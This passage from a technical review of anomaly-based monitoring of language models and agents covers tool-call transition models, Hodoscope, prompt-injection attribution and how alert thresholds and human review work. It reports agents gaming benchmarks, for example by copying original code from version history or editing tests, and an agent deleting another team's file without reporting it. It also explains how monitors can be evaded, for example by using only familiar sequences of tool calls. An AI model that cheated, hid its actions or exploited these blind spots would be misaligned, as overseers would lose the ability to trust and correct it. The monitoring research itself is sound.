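| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

For Qwen, every method improves with each increase in model size. The smallest model with both detectors matches the guard model that is about 20 times larger, at 36.7% against 36.0%. The paper presents this as a sign that anomaly detection can help more than a large increase in parameters.

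The comparison depends a good deal on the scheming collection, where the smallest Qwen guard had a recall of 35.8% even without a detector, against 24.8% for the largest guard. Adding both detectors raised the small guard's recall to 43.3%. On controlling answers, the large guard did clearly better, with 86.3% against 74.2% for the small monitor. The result also doesn't hold for Gemma, where the 2B model with both detectors averaged 34.8% and the 27B guard alone averaged 40.4%. All three Gemma combinations got worse between 9B and 27B, and adding both detectors at 27B gained only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest Gemma badly, because they used the same training settings at every size. They may be right, but then the evidence for steady improvement with size comes from only three Qwen models.

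A simpler alternative to anomaly detection might be to train the guard on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises. To test this, the team trained a separate guard for each held-out kind, using the original data plus the other six kinds. On Gemma 2 9B, recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, well above the 51.4% achieved by the monitor with both detectors. The added variety helped less on the other collections. Recall on jailbreaks reached 61.2%, below the 70.0% of the monitor with both detectors, and recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

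Some of these gains could come from similarities between the test collections, since the two kinds of tool-call deception resemble each other. To check this, the researchers trained separate guards on one extra kind each and counted a conversation as detected if any of the relevant guards flagged it. This pooled score was 60.1% for scheming and 69.5% for jailbreaks. The single guard trained on everything did better on scheming but worse on jailbreaks, and the researchers conclude that variety helps with only some failures.

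The comparison puts the single guard at a disadvantage, however. Each of the six separate guards is allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they can flag up to 6%, while the single guard can flag only 1%. At equal false-positive rates, varied training data would probably look better than it does in the paper.

### What carries over to deployed models

The restricted training set ensures that the guard models have not seen the failures they are tested on, but it also makes them weaker than deployed guards. A company that runs a chatbot will have trained its guard on jailbreaks, and probably on sycophancy too, so the 46.3% recall on jailbreaks is a poor guide to how any commercial monitor would perform. The comparison between a guard with an anomaly detector and the same guard without one, on a failure missing from its training, could still carry over. Such failures do reach the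 public, and Feng and colleagues cite the episode in April 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

How much a detector would help with the next unforeseen failure depends on the kind of failure. Across the seven collections, the gain ranges from none to almost 24 points, and a developer can't use the method to predict where a new failure would fall in that range. A detector is more likely to catch a failure that shows in the wording throughout a conversation than a single wrong action or a flaw in a line of code, though the failures that are harder to catch may do more damage.

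The seven kinds were also held out only from the monitors' final training. The base models, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, learned from large amounts of web text, which may have included descriptions of the methods behind the jailbreaks, published in 2023 and 2024. That could give these prompts lower perplexity than a new attack would have. But some of the jailbreaks use ciphers, which are easier to detect than a fluent story, so the 15-point gain from perplexity is compatible with the failure of perplexity filters on human-written role play.

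Some of the other gains could come from format. In the scheming collection, each reply contains private notes followed by an answer to the user, and a detector might flag any reply with notes, regardless of what they plan. Feng and colleagues ruled out length and reading level as cues, but Swahili is their only collection of unfamiliar harmless conversations. Testing the detector on harmless replies with visible notes, or on honest conversations in which a tool fails and the assistant admits it, would show how much of the recall reflects misalignment.

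Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even when the harm was of a known kind. Fixing this took both a new probe design and more varied training data. MOOD doesn't test that shift, because its training and test conversations have similar lengths. Instead of adding an anomaly score, Kramár and colleagues pass the cases in which the probe is uncertain to a large language model, which they consider inherently more robust to unfamiliar inputs. In one configuration, only 8% of the traffic went to this model. An unforeseen failure that the probe confidently scores as harmless would never reach the larger model, so an anomaly score could be a useful second reason to pass a conversation on.

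## Scoring the behaviour of agents

The monitors in MOOD score a whole conversation at once. They missed most deceptive tool calls, partly because one wrong action hardly changes an average over many tokens. The problem is worse for agents, whose trajectories can run to hundreds of steps. The alternative is to score each step separately.

A monitor can score an agent's action by the mean surprisal of its tokens, given the task and all earlier actions and results. This score reflects every detail of the action, so a random file name can raise it as much as a strange decision does. A monitor can instead score only the order of the tool names called, or turn each step into an embedding and measure distances or densities.

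Another way to discard detail is to sort actions into broad classes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems over time, illustrates this with a system that answers questions about drug interactions. Based on the system's past behaviour, the monitor assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer, such as one that cites a source or suggests asking a clinician. A confident answer with no source has a probability of 0.04, so its surprisal is 3.2 nats however the system words it. *CENTRY* adds that this surprisal doesn't prove the answer is harmful.

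### The order of tool calls

A transition model estimates how likely each tool is to follow the one before it. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built such models from twelve public collections of agent runs. If $C(q,a)$ is the number of times that tool $a$ followed tool $q$ in the reference runs, and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ tools, their estimate is

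$$\hat{P}(a\mid q)=\frac{C(q,a)+1}{\sum_{a'}C(q,a')+|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The added 1 serves the same purpose as in the N-gram filter for prompts.

Suppose an office assistant has five tools (search, read, draft, send and delete), and the reference runs contain 95 next steps after each one. The counts are invented.

| Step | Times seen | Estimated probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| search → read | 79 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
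| read → draft | 49 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| draft → send | 69 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| draft → delete | 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| delete → send | 19 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

On Monday the assistant finds a report, reads it, drafts an email, deletes an outdated copy of the draft and sends the email. The mean surprisal of these four transitions is 1.78 nats, and the deletion has the highest, at 4.61. On Tuesday it finds the company's salary records, reads them, drafts an email and sends it to a stranger. The mean is 0.42 nats, and no step is unusual. The monitor would flag Monday's routine deletion but miss Tuesday's leak, because its input includes which tools the assistant called but not the email's contents or recipient.

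A developer could fix this case by treating "send to an outside address" as a separate tool, but only if they anticipated the danger. Harmful steps also look common if the reference runs contain them, for example when agents have been cheating unnoticed for months.

Real agents call tools in a very predictable order. On five of the collections, Cho and colleagues measured an average surprisal of 0.64 nats per tool call (a perplexity of 1.9), compared with 1.69 nats (a perplexity of 5.4) for a model that ignores the previous call. This predictability makes a strange order easy to spot, but a familiar order is weak evidence that the run went well. The share of a run's steps that the transition model recognised separated different collections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but predicted whether the agent would fail at its task with an AUROC of only about 0.50.

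Failure predictions improved greatly once the researchers trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes. The classifier combined surprisal with features such as message length and error rate, and reached an AUROC of 0.941 on one set of customer-service tasks. On ATBench, the only collection with safety labels, it reached 0.894. A simpler monitor for coding agents, based on how often the agent loops, had an F1 of 0.904 after about a third of the run. However, 84% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have given a higher F1 of 0.914.

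The order of calls may also depend more on the agent's tools and instructions than on its underlying model. On the customer-service tasks, a single transition model built from the runs of four language models covered every step they took. A model with different aims might therefore produce a familiar sequence if given the same tools. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that an adversary can avoid detection by using only the usual pairs of steps.

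Security software has long applied the same idea to the sequence of requests a program makes to an operating system. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a version that raises an alert when an event isn't among the ten most likely to follow the previous two. This version catches unusual sequences but raises many alerts. It also ignores time, so two hundred emails sent in a minute would get the same score as two hundred sent in a month.

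### Averaged steps and ordered steps

Embeddings preserve some of the information that tool names leave out. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried the simplest way to use them, averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a trajectory and looking for trajectories whose average was an outlier. The normal trajectories were plans for customer requests and lists of tool calls. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three steps that didn't belong, such as searching for new apps to download during a request about a phone contract.

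The table lists results for three outlier detectors run on the averages, then for two of Advani's own models and a general language model used as a judge.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Matching the trajectory to the task | – | – | 0.82 |
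| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

About 46% of the test trajectories were anomalous, so flagging every one would give an F1 of 0.63. The first two detectors scored lower, and their precision matched that of random flagging. Advani attributes the poor results to averaging, which dilutes the unusual steps.

To match trajectories to tasks, Advani trained the embedding model to place each task close to its own trajectory and far from those of other tasks. The method can then flag a sequence of steps that doesn't suit the request, even if it would be normal for another request. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the method still ignored the order of the steps and transferred badly between the two trajectory formats.

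Trajectory Guard also takes into account the order of an agent's steps, using a recurrent network that reads them one by one and compresses them into a single vector. It compares this vector with the task's vector and also tries to rebuild the original steps from it. Sequences unlike the training data should be harder to rebuild. The combination reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for rebuilding alone, so most of the performance came from matching the task.

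The model was trained only on normal trajectories, but Advani chose its threshold using anomalies that GPT-5 had generated in the same way as the test anomalies. An operator facing an unforeseen failure would have no such examples. The precision and recall imply that about 5% of normal trajectories triggered a false alarm. On two outside collections, the model caught 86% of 3,802 recorded attacks and 92% of 184 multi-agent system failures. Those collections contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

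The method still does worse on longer trajectories because its summary vector has a fixed size. F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, and ten steps is still short for a coding agent. The method's main advantage over a judge model is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per trajectory, while the judge takes more than half a second.

### Rules, labels and the content of calls

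Several detectors described as anomaly detectors for agents don't estimate densities. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, extracts rules from normal runs. It sorts tools into levels by which ones usually come first, splits each run into short units, and has a language model summarise the conditions under which each unit occurs. A new run fails the structural check if it contains a unit that did not appear in the normal runs. If it passes, a language model checks its meaning.

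The check on meaning matters because an agent can use the normal tools in the normal order and still do the wrong thing. In one test scenario, for example, an agent that recommends a hospital department based on a patient's symptoms could send someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. Of 150 abnormal runs with familiar sequences, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught 148, while DeepSeek-V3 without the rules caught 113. Over all kinds of anomaly, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965, compared with 0.850 for the model alone.

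This test suits rules unusually well because both scenarios follow a fixed workflow. A coding agent that finds a new but legitimate route to a solution would fail the structural check. In a company's internal exercise, TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the order of steps, but the paper reports no false-positive rate for that exercise.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a fully supervised detector by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on about 60,000 trajectories, half of them with a synthetic error of known type and position. The errors include failed tasks, pointless loops and continuing after the task is finished. On held-out trajectories, fine-tuning raised the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs from 70% to 82%. The fine-tuned model identified the exact faulty step, with a matching description, in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for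 every untuned model. When the researchers left one of the five kinds of task out of training, detection on that kind barely fell, but the share of correctly located errors dropped from 53% to 38%. A reviewer would still have to search many of the flagged runs for the mistake.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) compares how well attacks can be detected from metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, and from embeddings of what each call sent and received. The classifiers were trained on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. A classifier given the metadata and the order of the calls reached an AUROC of only 0.640, while the same kind of classifier reached 0.917 with embeddings. A set of decision trees on pooled embeddings reached 0.975 without using the order.

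Pooling worked for Zavrak, although outlier detection on averages failed for Advani. The data differ, but labels probably explain much of the difference in results, because a classifier can learn which directions in the embedding indicate an attack, while an outlier detector has to treat all unusual directions alike. Zavrak also included the highest value in each dimension, which preserves some of the effect of a single unusual step.

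The metadata classifier's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 when the training and test sessions came from the same tasks, because it had learned which tools go with which task. The success with embeddings may also be partly an artefact. The normal sessions came from eight language models but all the attacked ones came from a single model, so the classifier could have recognised that model's style. Attacks that changed only what the agent sent to a tool, such as one file path, were the hardest to detect. In one test run, the classifier caught 37% of 57 such sessions.

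| Method | Labelled anomalies needed | Density method |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model | None for surprisal | Yes, over tool names |
| Outlier detectors on averaged embeddings | None for training | Some are, others only measure isolation |
| Trajectory Guard | For the threshold | No, it measures fit to the task and rebuilding error |
| TraceAegis | None | No, it uses rules and a language model |
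| TrajAD | For training | No |
| Zavrak's classifiers | For training | No |

### Comparing groups of agents

An agent that cheats systematically may do so hundreds of times, so its cheating looks normal compared with the rest of its behaviour. It may still look unusual compared with the behaviour of other agents. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares behaviour between groups, which can be different models on the same tasks or one model under different conditions.

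Hodoscope first splits every trajectory into single actions. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, describing what the agent did and why. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "read a range of lines from a source file", followed by a likely purpose. The summaries leave out file and project names so that similar actions from different projects end up together.

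An embedding model converts the summaries into vectors of 3,072 numbers, and a program called t-SNE arranges them on a flat map so that similar summaries lie close to each other. Hodoscope gives small groups extra weight at this stage to prevent large ones from determining the layout. It then estimates each group's density across the map by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averaging the bumps. If $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$ at point $p$ and there are $K$ groups, the final step is a subtraction:

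$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat{f}_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

A positive value means the group acts this way more than the others do on average. This invented example compares one model with two others.

| Kind of action | Model under review | Model B | Model C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Reading old versions of the code | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
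| Repairing an unusual installation error | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A search for globally rare actions would rank the installation error first. The difference in frequency favours behaviour that is both distinctive and frequent, so it puts the old versions of the code first, even though they are common in the first model's runs. Likelihood ratios for text use a similar comparison, but a ratio would also rank the installation error first, because it would divide 0.01 by zero.

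The reviewer can explore the map, where Hodoscope colours the regions with positive differences, or read actions in a suggested order. The order starts with the action that has the largest difference, then favours actions that have a large difference and are far from those already chosen. This reduces the number of similar actions the reviewer reads.

### What Hodoscope found

Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its designers have removed from software projects. When Zhong and colleagues compared the models tested on it, one cluster stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The model was finding the original code in each project's version history and copying it. Nobody had reported this loophole. The maintainers then removed the history and reran the affected models.

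| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. A drop of 12.5 points would then be a loss of two tasks, and chance could account for part of it. MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and took almost four times as long after the change, so the evidence against that model is much stronger.

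To measure how much reading the tool saves, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They added two cases with known problems. In ImpossibleBench, the coding tasks are unsolvable, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. In the other case, a faulty set-up of the SWE-bench coding benchmark let the model iQuest-Coder-V1 look up future corrections.

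| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour as a share of the group's actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Rank with Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank by density, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Rank by poor fit to other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Rank with random sampling | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On Commit0, more than one in six of the model's actions exploited the loophole, so a monitor looking for that model's rare actions would have checked the wrong ones first. Comparing the groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the densest parts of the misbehaving group's map, without the comparison, worked almost as well.

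These ranks also apply only if the reviewer is already looking at the right group. Commit0 had results from 15 models, and a reviewer who didn't suspect any particular model might have to read the start of several lists. Even so, a few actions per model is not much to read, and processing the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35.

Hodoscope depends on having a suitable group for comparison. If every model cheats equally often, the subtraction cancels the signal. A single disastrous action in one run won't form a cluster, so the method is better at finding repeated behaviour than one-off actions.

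It also leaves the final judgement to a person, because a distinctive cluster may only reflect a different way of debugging. The researchers gave an example to show why they didn't use a language model for this decision. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent searched a project's history for the answer, and the model called it "a routine investigation step". The model identified the action as cheating once they had explained the loophole.

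Examples found by a person can improve automated judges, though not reliably. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the judges' instructions, the AUROC of GPT-4o mini rose from 0.619 to 0.684. But for GPT-5.4 mini, which was already much better, recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples narrowed what it looked for.

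### Surprisal of actions and written reasoning

There is very little direct evidence on whether an agent's actions become more surprising, or the perplexity of its written reasoning rises, when it misbehaves. Most published work with token probabilities predicts whether an agent will fail, and the closest test of deception uses answers to questions instead of tool calls.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, averaged the probabilities of all the tokens that three open models sampled in each response, including the reasoning. They treated a low average as a possible sign of deception. This score gives extremely unlikely tokens less influence than perplexity does, because perplexity averages the logarithms of the probabilities. They tested it in situations where models sometimes deceive without being told to, and used another language model to label the deceptive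 responses.

For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, average token probability was a weaker signal than asking the model how likely its answer was to be true, which gave AUROCs between 0.716 and 0.884 on the two benchmarks. Token probability did better than the question for GPT-OSS-20B on one benchmark, but that result comes from only 33 deceptive responses. Both signals failed on a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, as did a third signal based on how firmly the model would defend its answer. All three had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

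In this test each model scored its own output, and a separate model trained on trusted trajectories might do better. The closest example is Angdembay's insider-threat detector, but its labels mark days on which an insider was active rather than individual malicious actions, so its results don't show that the malicious actions were the surprising ones.

These signals can be unstable predictors of failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), average token entropy separated failed from successful steps with AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806 in three simulated environments. After further training of the agent, the middle figure fell to 0.399, which means the relationship between entropy and failure had reversed. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) examined 500 coding trajectories, half of them failures. It found that entropy was related to failure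 in opposite directions in the reasoning and in the action that followed, so averaging over both would cancel some of the signal. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) derives 48 features from token confidence across a trajectory, but a model has to learn how to combine them from runs with known outcomes.

Action probabilities have a more specific use against injected instructions, where the monitor looks at how a probability changes instead of how low it is. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one part $X$ of the context $C$ and measures the effect on a proposed action $Y$:

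$$\Delta_X(Y;C)=\ln P(Y\mid C)-\ln P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent prepares to send a file to a stranger. The log-probability of that action is −2 with the full context, −2.5 without the user's request, and −14 without the email. The request contributes 0.5 nats and the email 12, so the agent is evidently following instructions in the email. Tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, showed this pattern when injections succeeded, while in normal runs the user's request contributed most. *AttriGuard* (2026) defines a similar change in log-probability but weakens the influence of all earlier tool results together. Neither method would detect an agent that misbehaves without outside instructions.

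Researchers have mostly measured properties of written reasoning other than its probability. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cuts a model's reasoning short at different points and forces an answer each time. A model that exploits a loophole can often earn its reward after a small part of the reasoning, even if the text looks innocent. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all, and whether the reasoning's content and exact wording matter. It tried these measures on models deliberately trained to reason in pathological ways, so it is unclear how well the measures work when such problems arise without deliberate training.

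## Thresholds, false alarms and human review

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless conversations usually outnumber misaligned ones by so much that most flags are still wrong. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are misaligned. A monitor with a recall of 45.7%, the best average in the main MOOD results, raises 457 true alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate it also raises 9,990 false ones, from the 999,000 harmless conversations. Its precision is 457 out of 10,447, or 4.4%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of traffic that is misaligned, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate,

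$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

The guard model alone has a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 3.7%. Adding the anomaly scores finds 69 more misaligned conversations without adding false alarms, but a reviewer still has to read about 22 harmless conversations for each misaligned one. Better recall would improve precision only slightly, since even perfect recall would give a precision of 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping the combined monitor's recall would raise precision to 31%. However, a stricter threshold also lowers recall, and the detectors in MOOD added little to the guard even at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

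### When the failure is common

Precision is much higher for failures that happen often. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

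The table applies the recall and false-positive rate from the first example to a million runs of four agents. Nobody has measured the MOOD monitors on these runs, so the figures show only the effect of frequency.

| Traffic | Share that is misaligned | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.1% | 457 | 9,990 | 4.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3,656 | 9,920 | 26.9% |
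| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 18,737 | 9,590 | 66.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36,560 | 9,200 | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 286,996 | 3,720 | 98.7% |

The cheating rates are uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which would put the precision between 36% and 79%.

The last row is also too optimistic if the anomaly score uses Gemini 3.8 Flash's own runs as reference data, because cheating would look normal.

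### Setting a threshold from reference data

To set a threshold, an operator can set aside $n$ harmless items that played no part in training the scoring model, and rank each new item against them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse what this ranking guarantees. For a score $S$ that is higher for stranger items, the conformal p-value of a new item $x$ is

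$$p(x)=\frac{1+|\{i:S(x_i)\ge S(x)\}|}{n+1}$$

If three of 99 reference conversations score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. An operator who flags every item with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ will flag a harmless item with probability at most $\alpha$, because a harmless item from the same source as the $n$ reference items is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The score can be a perplexity, a distance or anything else. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds even for a score that doesn't help detect anomalies.

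Feng and colleagues used 2,160 safe conversations for calibration, so a p-value limit of 0.01 flags anything that scores above the 21st-highest of them. The lowest possible p-value is 1/2,161, so this reference set can't support a false-positive rate below about 0.05%.

The guarantee holds on average over the reference sets the operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that an operator with an "unlucky" set may get too many false alarms indefinitely, because the same set calibrates every item. With 2,160 reference conversations and a limit of 0.01, the actual false-positive rate has a 95% chance of being between 0.6% and 1.4%, or about 6,000 to 14,000 false alarms in the first example. As a remedy, Bates and colleagues propose a more cautious p-value that is valid for at least a chosen share of reference sets, such as 95%, though it lowers recall somewhat.

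Sharing a reference set also causes trouble when a monitor combines p-values to test a whole batch of traffic, because it makes the p-values dependent. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the reference set, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

Reviewers care more about the share of flags that are wrong. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate to a chosen level $\alpha$. It sorts the p-values of $m$ items from lowest to highest and flags the first $k$ items, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure also limits the rate when the p-values are conformal, again on average over reference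 sets.

The procedure is hard to use when failures are rare. Suppose an operator has 2,160 reference items and wants at most half of the flags among a million conversations to be wrong. No p-value can be below 1/2,161, so the procedure must flag at least 926 conversations or none. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides a bound on the share of flags that are false alarms. The bound holds at every threshold at once, so an operator can look at the flags before choosing a threshold.

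### When normal traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that harmless traffic still comes from the same source as the reference items. Suppose 1% of the harmless conversations in the first example are in Swahili, and the monitor flags 97.8% of them, as the guard with both detectors did in MOOD. False alarms would almost double to about 19,700, and precision would fall to 2.3%. The extra flags are statistically correct, because the Swahili conversations come from a different source than the reference items.

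Recalibrating on recent traffic can restore the intended false-alarm rate, and a few examples may remove most of the false alarms, as 20 Swahili conversations did for the Mahalanobis detector. But nobody has checked the recent traffic for new failures. If one in a thousand conversations is misaligned, about two of 2,160 new reference items will be misaligned, too few to matter much. If an agent cheats in 8% of its runs, about 170 reference runs will contain cheating. Even a score that ranked every cheating run above all other runs would then miss most of the cheating, because the threshold would be near the top of the cheating runs' scores.

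A sudden rise in the share of flagged traffic is a useful warning that the reference data may be out of date. The operator can't tell from the rise alone whether an attack or a new group of customers caused it.

### Good results that did not transfer

A monitor's recall can change with the traffic even more than its false-positive rate does. In October 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared fifteen detectors of injected instructions, which, unlike anomaly scores, are classifiers trained on labelled examples.

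Zhuowen Liu collected harmless tool outputs like the ones an agent reads by replaying the correct tool calls supplied with each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls, and counted an output as injected if it had changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for six of the detectors.

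| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA result would miss almost 98% of the AgentDojo injections. The fifteen detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were unrelated (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.01).

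PIGuard's training data explain much of its result. They included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but none of the attack strings used in the test. They also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. In tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unlike the training data.

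False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, but rates on ordinary prose did not predict them. At its default threshold, the ProtectAI v2 detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. Since one flagged output is enough to stop a task, it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 100 harmless outputs per task would be stopped in 63% of its tasks, assuming errors are independent.

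An anomaly score isn't trained on attack examples, so it can't fail in exactly the way PIGuard did. But it depends just as much on its reference data, and a threshold set on emails may be useless for structured tool outputs. Format alone can shift scores a lot. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. Operators therefore need to calibrate on outputs from their own agent's tools, and Liu's replay method is an easy way to produce harmless ones.

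Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test. This favours the detectors, because a deployed monitor's threshold has to be set before the outputs it will score are available.

### What a flag can trigger

Blocking is the only response that prevents the harm outright, but every false alarm costs a user an answer or a finished task. If stopping a misaligned conversation is worth $L$ and wrongly blocking a harmless one costs $c$, blocking is worthwhile when

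$$\frac{L}{c}>\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

At a precision of 4.4%, blocking is justified only if the harm it prevents is at least about 22 times as bad as a wrong block. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, while excessive flattery probably doesn't. At the 26.9% precision calculated for GPT-6.2 Astra, the ratio falls to 2.7.

A second check by a stronger model can remove most false alarms before anyone acts on them. If the stronger model rereads the 10,447 flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the misaligned ones and 5% of the harmless ones, about 411 true alarms and 500 false ones remain. Precision rises from 4.4% to 45%, while overall recall falls from 45.7% to 41.1%. The stronger model is more expensive to run, but it reads only about 1% of the traffic.

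According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage search selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review. The search found four models that had reached the open internet. Because such a search covers old transcripts, it can establish what happened but not prevent it, and this one did not find a January incident until August.

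A flag is useless if the system neither acts on it nor records it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both blocking and logging. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected traffic for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. A narrow search like this can produce far fewer flags than an anomaly score with a threshold set to flag 1% of traffic, but it requires knowing what to look for.

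Reviewers have time to read only a small fraction of what monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents each week, and that people read about 50. At that pace, the 10,447 flags in the first example would take four years to read. A random sample of 50 of those flags would contain about two misaligned conversations.

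Human review also takes time, and the agent may keep running in the meantime. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pausing an agent as soon as a monitor flags it would limit the damage, but it would also interrupt harmless work.

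### What survives every filter

Automated filters stand between the 100,000 flags and the 50 transcripts that people read. They have to discard 99.95% of the flags, so they can matter as much as the monitor. For a real attack, the chance of a response is a product:

$$P(\text{escalated})=P(\text{flagged})\times P(\text{kept}\mid\text{flagged})\times P(\text{escalated}\mid\text{kept})$$

If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 30% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks that reach them, the company responds to only 22% of attacks. Publishing only the 90% figure would be very misleading.

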